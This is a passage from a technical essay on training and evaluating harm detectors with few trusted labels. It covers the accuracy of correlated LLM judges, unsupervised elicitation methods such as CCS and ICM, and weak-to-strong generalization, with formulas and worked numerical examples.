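If three independent labellers are each 80% accurate, any two of them agree on 68% of cases, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. Each *E* is therefore 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, and the formula gives *a₁* = √0.36 = 0.6, which correctly corresponds to 80% accuracy. The majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, and when all three agree they are right 98.5% of the time. If accuracies differ, the best rule weights each vote by ln(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)), so a labeller with 95% accuracy counts for about twice as much as one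 with 80%.

The error in the estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled cases, the same rate as with trusted labels. But Fu and colleagues' error bound also grows with 1/*a*⁵, where *a* measures how far the weakest labeller's accuracy is above chance. If that labeller is 65% accurate instead of 80%, *a* halves and the bound becomes 32 times larger.

Harm is rarely half of the data. Jaffe and colleagues handle unequal classes, and labellers whose accuracy differs between them, by using covariances instead of average products. Their approach extends *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), which used covariances to rank labellers. In the notation of the previous section, the covariance of two labellers' votes is

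4*π*(1 − *π*) × (1 − *ρ*₊ − *ρ*₋) × (1 − *ρ*₊′ − *ρ*₋′),

where the primes mark the second labeller's flip rates. The first factor is 1 when half the cases are harmful but only 0.04 at a 1% base rate. For two judges with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, measuring the covariance to within 5% (one standard error) takes about 370 unlabelled cases in the first situation and 67,000 in the second. Since no expert has to look at them, this is usually affordable.

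### When two labellers are copies

Now suppose that labellers 1 and 2 are copies of each other and labeller 3 is independent, with all three still 80% accurate. The copies always agree, so *E₁₂* = 1, but *E₁₃* and *E₂₃* are still 0.36. The formula then gives *a₁* = *a₂* = 1 and *a₃* = 0.36, which correspond to estimated accuracies of 100% for the copies and 68% for labeller 3. With these estimates, labeller 3 has no effect on the weighted vote, and the copies' labels are treated as certain although one in five is wrong. More unlabelled data makes the estimates more precise but doesn't correct them.

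Knowing each labeller's true accuracy is not enough to combine their votes correctly when the labellers are not independent. In balanced data, if five identical copies of a labeller with 80% accuracy vote "harmful" and an independent labeller with 95% accuracy votes "harmless", the probability that the case is harmful is 17%. Treating all six as independent gives 98%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes the same failure, where assuming independence produces the opposite label with near-certainty even though the calculation uses every judge's correct accuracy.

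### How similar language models' errors are

Language models learn from overlapping text by similar methods, so they can be expected to behave partly like copies of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

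Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel of LLM judges. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors, *φ*, was 0.39. For *k* judges, the number of independent votes that they are worth is roughly

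*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

which is 2.2 for this panel. As *k* grows, the number approaches 1/*φ*, so even an unlimited supply of similar judges would be worth only 2.6 votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of cases and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the cases where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 2.0 on a test of choosing the better of two responses, which is closer to what a reward model does. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth four to six independent votes.

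A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model on other tasks too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

A common remedy is to choose judges from different companies, but this seems to help little. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not buy much. If two judges miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of harmful requests and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

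*p₁p₂* + *r*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)).

If two judges each miss 20% of harmful requests and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, about 10% of harmful requests get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting both miss rates to 15% reduces it to 7%. In tests of 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from about 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the models.

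Those figures come from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Gorbett and colleagues found that probes' mistakes were no more independent than those in text answers. Probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate.

When harm is rare, even mildly correlated errors can make agreement between judges poor evidence of their accuracy. Suppose each judge has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, at a base rate of 1%. If two judges' false positives have a correlation of 0.15, their shared false positives add as much covariance as all the harmful requests do. With three such judges and a known base rate, the covariance method would estimate their balanced accuracy at 110%. That figure is impossible, which at least shows that something is wrong, but with weaker judges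 the same problem would produce wrong estimates that look plausible.

### Better ways to combine judges

More complex voting rules did little to improve Kohli's panel. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly below the simple majority, and weighting judges by their measured accuracy scored 72.2%. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting.

Other methods try to model the dependence. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies the three-labeller formula to every possible trio and takes the median estimate for each labeller. On film reviews labelled by simple word rules, this raised F1 from 64.8 to 68.1, while estimating the accuracies from the same number of true labels gave 71.8. The median helps if most trios contain no dependent pair. In Kohli's panel, all 36 pairs of judges had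 positively correlated errors, so there may be no trio without a dependent pair.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead models each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and hidden factors that influence several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. It separates correlations caused by direct links between particular judges from those caused by a few shared factors, then treats the factor that explains the most shared variation as quality. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores.

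Kohli argues that methods of this type face the same limit as the others, but did not test CARE. The two results are compatible, because a 26.8% cut in the panel's 28% error rate would still leave 20.5%, compared with about 6% for independent judges. CARE's weak point is its assumption that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. The early reward model chose the better-styled answer over the better one more often than not, which suggests that style can sometimes be stronger. When this assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues recommend using a small set of human-rated examples to identify which factor represents quality. Models that estimate only the links between judges can discount redundant votes, but they do not explicitly account for shared influences such as style, as *VoirDire* (2026) notes.

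Some shared errors can be detected without any labels. Gorbett and colleagues show each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", in separate prompts. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, so counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error. After correction for a tendency to answer "yes", the check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which can't be distinguished from a correct answer without labels. Gorbett and colleagues prove that these votes alone cannot give a higher minimum.

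### What trusted labels add

The first use of trusted labels is to determine whether the labellers are mostly right or mostly wrong. The products *a₁a₂*, *a₁a₃* and *a₂a₃* do not change if every *a* changes sign, so three labellers who are right 80% of the time agree with each other exactly as often as three who are wrong 80% of the time. The usual solution is to assume that most labellers do better than chance. Nine trusted labels can replace that assumption here, because a labeller with 80% accuracy will match most of them with 98% probability.

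Trusted labels also expose copies quickly. The formula rated the two copies 100% accurate, which a single verified mistake disproves, and 14 trusted labels give a 96% chance of finding at least one such mistake. Measuring how strongly labellers' errors correlate takes more labels. Kohli's estimate became stable at about 200 labelled cases.

Setting the weights properly takes even more trusted cases, because the developer has to estimate each labeller's actual accuracy. The table shows how many cases the developer needs to do this at 95% confidence for a labeller that is right 80% of the time. To measure recall, the developer needs all of these cases to be harmful, and the last column shows how many random checks it takes to find them when 1% of cases are harmful.

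| Margin of error | Trusted cases | Random checks for recall |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 61 | 6,100 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 24,600 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 68,300 |
| ±1 point | 6,147 | 614,700 |

On the film reviews, where the classes are balanced, just 120 trusted labels gave better results than 40,000 unlabelled reviews. Chen and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the word rules from each source separately and from both together. The unlabelled reviews alone gave an F1 of 68.1, even with the median correction. Trusted labels alone gave 64.7 with 40 labels, 68.9 with 120 and 70.8 with 400. Combining the two was best from 80 labels upwards, though by 400 it was only 0.2 points better than trusted labels alone. Dependence between the rules biases the unlabelled estimate, and more reviews cannot remove that bias, whereas the error from trusted labels keeps shrinking as labels are added.

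For LLM judges, the best use of trusted labels may be to find the most accurate judge and drop the rest. On a second set of sentence pairs, Kohli's best judge scored 84.2% and the panel scored 77.7%. Detecting a gap of that size takes roughly 200 trusted labels if the classes are reasonably balanced. I would look for the best judge before paying for a larger panel.

### Confidence intervals without independence

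Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, do not assume that labellers' errors are independent. They use a small trusted set to estimate each labeller's error rate, allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. They then consider every assignment of label probabilities consistent with those error rates and the observed votes. For any group of cases, the confidence interval runs from the lowest to the highest average probability of harm among these assignments.

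Suppose that, in the example of two copies and an independent labeller, 100 trusted labels put each labeller's accuracy at 80%, with a standard error of four points. Allowing for one standard error, the method gives a range of 76% to 100% for how often a case is harmful when all three vote "harmful". The true figure is 94%. The three-labeller formula gives 100%, and a calculation that uses the correct accuracies but assumes independence gives 98.5%. The method's range is wide, but it contains the true figure and can be calculated without knowing that two of the labellers are copies.

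If the allowances cover the errors in all the estimated rates with probability at least 1 − *δ*, then with at least that probability the intervals for all groups are correct at once, including groups that the developer picks after seeing other results. Álvarez and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets with 100 trusted labels each, and report that with allowances of one standard error, the intervals contained the true proportions in every case. Allowances that small are not enough to guarantee this at a high confidence level.

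The method's own predictions had the lowest or joint-lowest error rate on seven of the eight datasets. On text-message spam, their error rate was 8%, against 32% for a majority vote. However, only one of the competing methods also used the 100 trusted labels, so part of the advantage probably comes from those labels.

Assuming so little makes the intervals wide for small groups of cases or when there are few labellers. Harmful requests are a small group at any realistic base rate, and an error rate averaged over all cases is a poor guide to the error rate on them. To get a useful interval for missed harm, a developer would need enough verified harmful examples to estimate error rates on harmful cases separately.

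## Using unlabelled data when only a few examples are verified

A developer with 200 verified requests often has millions more with no label, not even one from a rule or an LLM judge. These requests show which inputs are common and which resemble one another, but not which are harmful. They can replace labels only if something links these patterns to harm, for example if similar requests almost always belong to the same class. Self-training gets this link from similarity between inputs, while more recent methods get it from a pretrained language model.

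### Self-training

Suppose the developer has 200 trusted labels and 100,000 unlabelled requests. Self-training has four steps:

1. Train a detector on the trusted labels.
2. Run it on the unlabelled requests and treat its verdicts as labels, called pseudolabels.
3. Keep only the pseudolabels with scores close to 0 or 1, say below 0.05 or above 0.95.
4. Retrain on the trusted labels and the kept pseudolabels, then return to step 2.

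Retraining a detector on examples it has flagged can improve it, because those examples contain features that the trusted ones lacked. If some trusted examples name a spyware product, the first detector will flag other requests that name it. Many of those requests also contain phrases like "without her noticing", so the retrained detector learns these phrases and can flag requests that name no product.

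Spreading trusted labels to similar unlabelled examples relies on the cluster assumption, which says that inputs of each class form dense groups with few inputs in the gaps between classes. If the groups are pure and clearly separated, one trusted label per group is enough. But people who fear that a partner is tracking them use much the same phrases as people who want to track a partner, so "harmful" labels spread to harmless requests.

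Retraining also makes early mistakes harder to undo. Suppose 30 of the 200 trusted requests are stories, all harmless, while a few of the 15,000 unlabelled stories are harmful. A simple detector that can't tell harmful stories from harmless ones might estimate the chance of harm as (harmful + 1)/(total + 2), which is 1/32, or 3%. That is low enough for step 3 to keep every story as "harmless", and retraining then lowers the estimate to 1/15,032, or 0.007%. If an expert then verifies a harmful story, the estimate rises to only 0.01%. If the expert had verified it before self-training, the estimate would have risen to 6%, and step 3 would have left the stories out.

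The confidence filter gives less protection against wrong "harmful" pseudolabels when harm is rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a first detector might confidently flag half of the harmful requests and only 1% of the harmless ones. Of its 1,490 "harmful" pseudolabels, 990 would be wrong. A student trained on imperfect labels can sometimes correct them, but only under further conditions.

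### Limits on what unlabelled data can save

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, studied how much unlabelled data helps without any assumption that ties inputs to labels. They gave the learner the exact distribution of inputs, as if from an infinite supply of unlabelled data. In their simplest case, each input is a single number and an unknown threshold separates the classes. Without unlabelled data, ln(1/*δ*)/*ε* trusted labels are enough for an error rate of at most *ε* with probability 1 − *δ*. When the learner knows the distribution, (ln(1/*δ*) + ln 2)/(2*ε*) are enough. For *ε* = 5% and *δ* = 1%, these come to 92 and 53 labels. They also prove that, for small *ε*, no method can do much better than the second figure even when it knows the distribution, so unlimited unlabelled data saves at most about half of the labels.

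Unlabelled data only slightly reduce the number of trusted labels needed, because stretching the number line can make any smooth distribution uniform without changing the order of the inputs. The shape of the distribution therefore gives no information about where the threshold is. Trusted labels narrow the threshold to a gap between the two classes, and unlabelled data only help the learner find the middle of that gap.

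Assuming that the data forms clusters can increase errors even when the clusters are real. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with two equally common, bell-shaped classes, one twice as wide as the other. Moving the threshold from the best point to the sparsest point between the classes raises the sum of their error rates from about 17% to 21%. If the wider class is the harmful one, the miss rate rises from 12% to 21%. When the classes are equally wide and closer together, the best threshold can be at the densest point of the unlabelled data, where a method that looks for gaps would never put it.

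The saving in labels can exceed a constant factor, contrary to a conjecture by Ben-David and colleagues. In *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (2013), Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi constructed a problem in which a learner that knows the input distribution soon reaches a low error, while any learner without that knowledge can do little better than guess. For a fixed, finite set of candidate detectors, *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019) describes a cap on the saving proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates. For 1,000 candidates, that logarithm is about 7.

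Large theoretical gains from unlabelled data may also be of little practical use. Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart*, point out that these gains often depend on a property of the input distribution that the unlabelled sample is too small to confirm, so the developer can't tell whether the gain is real before paying for labels. For gains that unlabelled data can confirm, they prove that an ordinary supervised learner gets within a constant factor of the same error with roughly the square of the number of labels needed when using unlabelled data. The saving could still be large, such as hundreds of labels instead of tens of thousands.

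### Finding consistent labels inside a language model

A pretrained language model can supply the link between inputs and labels that raw data lack, because its activations often already separate true statements from false ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on these activations without labels. It turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training minimises the average of

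[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one that outputs 0.5 twice.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. When the prompt included wrong answers to other questions, one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS did not get worse. Burns and colleagues balanced the two classes in every dataset, which favoured CCS. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so they reported the accuracy of whichever reading scored higher on the test set. With 21 trusted labels, a developer could pick the right reading 98% of the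 time for a probe that is 71% accurate.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for the labels directly. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), gives a set of labelled cases *D* the score

*U*(*D*) = *α* · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

Here *P*(*D*) measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others. It sums the log probabilities the model gives each label when the other labelled cases are in its prompt. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked correct, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. Without *I*(*D*), giving every case the same label could score well.

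Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and repeats three steps. It first picks a case and gives it the label the model predicts from the other labels. It then resolves any contradictions. Finally, it keeps the change if *U* rises, and sometimes if *U* falls, though less often as the search goes on. The developer then trains the model on the resulting labels.

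The table shows the percentage of test cases each approach got right. The CCS figures use the model's best layer and the better reading of the probe.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (benchmark labels) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (benchmark labels) |
| Which response is better? (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one human label per pair) |

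Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant did as well on average as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. The scores came from another reward model.

Much simpler methods explain most of these results. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. This alone closed 53–93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. They also tried a form of self-training that uses the model's answers as examples in the next prompt. Combined with a check for contradictions, it closed 83–100% of the gap. Keeping only the most confident answers added little after the first round.

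Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original results. On TruthfulQA, the contradiction check used the true labels to decide which answers had to match, so it leaked information about those labels. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 cases, and a developer without trusted labels would not know when to stop.

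The simple methods also stopped helping as data grew. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples raised accuracy by around ten points with true labels. With these methods, accuracy rose less or not at all, and in some cases fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues' explanation is that small training runs mostly bring out abilities the model already has, while larger ones teach it something new, which requires correct labels. They did not run ICM at this scale.

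### Many labellings are equally consistent

The main objection to these methods is that properties other than truth are also consistent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves this for CCS. For any yes-or-no property *h* of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* makes both terms of the loss zero. There are 2^1,000 ways to label 1,000 questions, and all of them achieve zero loss. A linear probe can't express most of these labellings. Which one it learns depends on what is most prominent in the activations, and that isn't guaranteed to be the truth.

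In one test, Farquhar and colleagues randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The CCS probes' accuracy at identifying whether the reviews were positive fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

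Burns suggested in 2022 that a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what many people and groups believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

Wen and colleagues reply that ICM addresses the problem by also requiring labels to predict one another. This rules out labellings that follow no pattern the model can recognise, but labels that follow Alice's opinion also predict one another well. When Wen and colleagues tested ICM on poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance because nothing in the model linked the sun to quality. They accept that people still have to check whether the model has interpreted a concept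 as intended. AISI lists as a further open question whether consistency across any fixed number of related questions is enough to ensure consistency overall.

According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), such methods work if the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. This is the kind of link between inputs and labels that the 2008 results require. For a harm detector, it means that the model's existing concept of harm has to match the developer's policy.

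### Tests on harder data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested these methods on data that lack the usual advantages of benchmarks. They replaced ICM with self-training through prompts, which gives similar accuracy with much less compute. No method performed reliably well.

In their first set of tests, Canavan and colleagues added distracting features. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two maths solutions at random, most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. On statements by politicians, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness, even though the prompt specified correctness. The exception, an ensemble of probes, did not help on a similar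 test with toxic comments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed dealing with distractors by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on some of their data and saw no reason to change their conclusions.

The second set varied the class balance, which matters most for harm detection. The task was to rank malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on the larger of two models, but only 0.67 on the smaller. On the larger model, a few reliable labels from an easy, unrelated task were therefore more useful than unlabelled data from the task itself.

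Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. In a shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they report that self-training ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, so ICM with fine-tuning might do better. Their larger worry is that people will most want to use these methods where nobody has true labels to test them, so a failure could go unnoticed.

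### Choosing among candidate labellings

A small set of trusted labels can expose many of these failures. Suppose a developer has *K* candidate labellings from different prompts, probes and starting points, and one of them is right. If the developer fixes the list before looking at the trusted labels, the argument given earlier for candidate detectors applies. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the developer can rule out every candidate with an error rate above *ε* by using

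*n* = (ln *K* + ln(1/*δ*))/*ε*

trusted labels. For *K* = 1,000, *ε* = 5% and *δ* = 1%, this is (6.9 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 230. A million candidates would need only 368. If unlabelled data and a language model can reduce 2^1,000 possible labellings to a list that includes the right one, choosing from the list is cheap.

Assuming that one candidate is right is a strong assumption when the best methods are 70–90% accurate. Without it, the standard guarantee of choosing a candidate whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the best requires 2 ln(2*K*/*δ*)/*ε*² labels, or about 9,800 here.

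A 5% error tolerance is also too loose when only 1% of requests are harmful, because a candidate that labels everything harmless has an error rate of 1%. That candidate would agree with all 230 random labels about 10% of the time. A candidate that is wrong only about harmful stories, which make up one request in 1,000, would agree with all of them 79% of the time. To limit the share of harmful requests missed to 5%, the developer needs 230 *harmful* cases. Finding them takes about 23,000 random checks, which cost $2.3 million at the attorneys' rate.

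Experts can get more from each label by checking cases on which the candidates disagree. If one candidate is right and each checked case rules out half of those remaining, ten labels are enough to find it among 1,000, whatever the base rate. But experts using this method won't check harmful stories that every candidate labels as harmless, because the candidates agree on them.

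## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a developer uses a less capable model, the teacher, to label data for a more capable one, the student. The aim is for the student to learn the task without also learning the teacher's mistakes. This would help a developer who has only enough trusted labels to train a small model, or whose human labellers can't judge the hardest cases. Students often outperform their teachers, but the gain shrinks or disappears when the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern that the student can learn.

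### The 2023 experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Since nobody could test this directly, they used small models in place of the people:

1. Train a small model on true labels, then use it to label new examples.
2. Train a large model on those weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels, as an estimate of the best it could do. This is the ceiling.

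They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

In one test, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that classified 56.6% of test images correctly. The student, a stronger vision model, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points over its teacher, a PGR of 42%. A PGR of 0% means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 100% means that the weak labels worked as well as true ones.

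The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The table shows the results.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two balanced classes | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss" raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and largest student |
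| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Choosing the better of two ChatGPT responses (reward modelling) | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the responses, without preference labels, added 10–20 points |

The confidence loss adds a term that trains the student towards its own predictions. Suppose the teacher labels a request harmless, but the student gives it an 80% chance of being harmful. Ordinary training pushes the student's score towards 0. The added term rounds the score up to 1 and pushes towards that, so if the two terms have equal weight, the combined target is 0.5. This makes it easier for the student to disagree with the teacher, but like self-training, it can also reinforce the student's mistakes.

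The reward modelling result was the most discouraging for AI safety. A PGR of 10% means that if the teacher picks the better response 60% of the time and the ceiling is 70%, the student picks it only 61% of the time. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

That was in 2023, and later models seem to need less supervision. For example, a reward model that Wen and colleagues trained without human labels worked about as well on average as one trained with them. On question answering and mathematics, where answers can be checked, filtering the weak labels has since closed most of the remaining gap.

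### How neighbouring examples correct wrong labels

A stronger model that perfectly reproduced a weaker model's labels would also reproduce every mistake in them. The stronger model can do better only if the correct labels are easier for it to learn than the errors. Pretraining makes this plausible, because a capable model may already represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests and only need to learn that the developer wants requests labeled by that difference.

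Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem about neighbours, such as two paraphrases of the same request. They assume the student usually gives neighbours the same verdict. The student can then correct a wrong label on one request by learning from its correctly labelled neighbours.

Suppose the teacher flags 800 of 1,000 harmful requests and misses 200. The student learns to flag 760 of the 800, or 95%, and also flags every paraphrase of those 760. How many of the missed requests it catches depends on an "expansion" number, *c*. If *c* = 0.9, any large share of the correctly labelled requests has paraphrases among at least 0.9 times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. The 760 requests therefore have paraphrases among at least 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% of the 200 missed requests, which is 171. The student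 flags those too, so it flags at least 931 harmful requests, compared with the teacher's 800.

The theorem puts this in terms of how often the student disagrees with the teacher, which a developer can measure. If the student always gives neighbours the same verdict, its true error rate on a class is at most

disagreement + *ρ*(1 − 1.5*c*),

where *ρ* is the teacher's flip rate for that class and must be below one half. (There is an extra term for students that sometimes treat neighbours differently.) In the example, the student disagrees with the teacher on 21.1% of harmful requests, so the bound is 21.1% − 7%, or about 14%. This is looser than the direct count but still better than the teacher's 20%. If *c* were 0.3, the bound would be 32%, which promises no improvement.

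Expansion fails for the kind of systematic error described in earlier sections. If a judge misses nearly every harmful request written as a story, and the neighbours of a story are other stories, few of the missed requests have correctly labelled neighbours, so *c* is close to zero.

A second theorem covers examples that the teacher left unlabelled. If those examples have enough neighbours among the labelled ones, with roughly the right mix of correct and incorrect labels, the student's judgments generalise to them.

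Lang and colleagues tested both results on film reviews. Their teacher was a rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label if they appeared equally often. The student was a linear classifier that took a pretrained language model's representation of the text as input. The table shows the highest error rates in five training runs.

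| Reviews | Estimated *c* | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error on unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but did not reduce the total on positive ones. A harm detector could similarly correct its teacher's false alarms while missing as many harmful requests. The choice of student also matters. One that only counted words could fit the labels perfectly by looking for "incredible" and "horrible" and learn nothing else.

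A developer can estimate *c* by using trusted labels to check which of the teacher's labels are right. The developer also needs a way to generate neighbours, since a random sample will seldom contain two paraphrases of the same request. Lang and colleagues generated them with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. The theorem depends on the worst group of cases, but checking every possible group would take too much computation, so they trained students on many samples and took the lowest value they found. The true *c* could be lower. Estimating *c* is harder for rare harms, because a developer with 20 verified harmful requests and a judge that misses 10% of them has only about two missed requests to work from.

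*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces the correction to "overlap" examples, which contain both a pattern the teacher can recognize and one that only the student can learn. The spyware example from the section on self-training works the same way. The teacher recognizes product names, and the student learns the telltale phrases that appear with them. If the two patterns never appear together, the student has no way to link them.

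### How disagreement limits the student's error

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a simpler formula for the gain. Their models predict numbers, and they measure the distance between two models by the average squared difference between their predictions. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

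If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student still differs from it by 0.05 after training, the student's error is at most 0.15. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The student fits the teacher's labels as closely as any model in its class can.
- The class is convex, meaning that averaging the predictions of any two models in it gives another model in it.
- The class contains a model that always predicts the true value.

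The proof treats each model as a point, with the student at the point in its class closest to the teacher. If the lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth met at an acute angle, a small step from the student towards the truth would bring it closer to the teacher. That step would stay inside the class because the class is convex, so the student could not have been the closest point. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from student to teacher and from student to truth.

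Convexity holds if the developer trains only a linear layer on top of fixed activations, as with a linear probe. It generally fails if the developer trains the whole network. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for finite data and for model classes that only approximate the truth. If the best model in the class has an error of *ε*, the bound grows by a term proportional to √*ε*. Two other terms shrink with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving these terms takes 16 times as many labels.

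In experiments on predicting properties of molecules, the student's gain over the teacher was close to the disagreement between them, but the extra terms still mattered. In one set of tests, subtracting the disagreement from the teacher's error predicted an error of 0.90 for the best student, whose actual error was 1.07. The formula was more useful for choosing between students, since the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error.

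A student that disagrees with its teacher may be more or less accurate than the teacher. When Charikar and colleagues trained the weaker model on the stronger one's labels, the disagreement matched the *loss* in accuracy, so a developer needs trusted labels to tell which model is better. For yes-or-no verdicts, experts need to check only the cases where the two models disagree, because exactly one model is right in each. If the student is right in 80% of disagreements, checking 20 at random has about an 80% chance of showing that the student is better, at the usual 5% significance level. When harm is rare, most disagreements may involve harmless requests, so experts should separately check requests that only the teacher flags and those that only the student flags.

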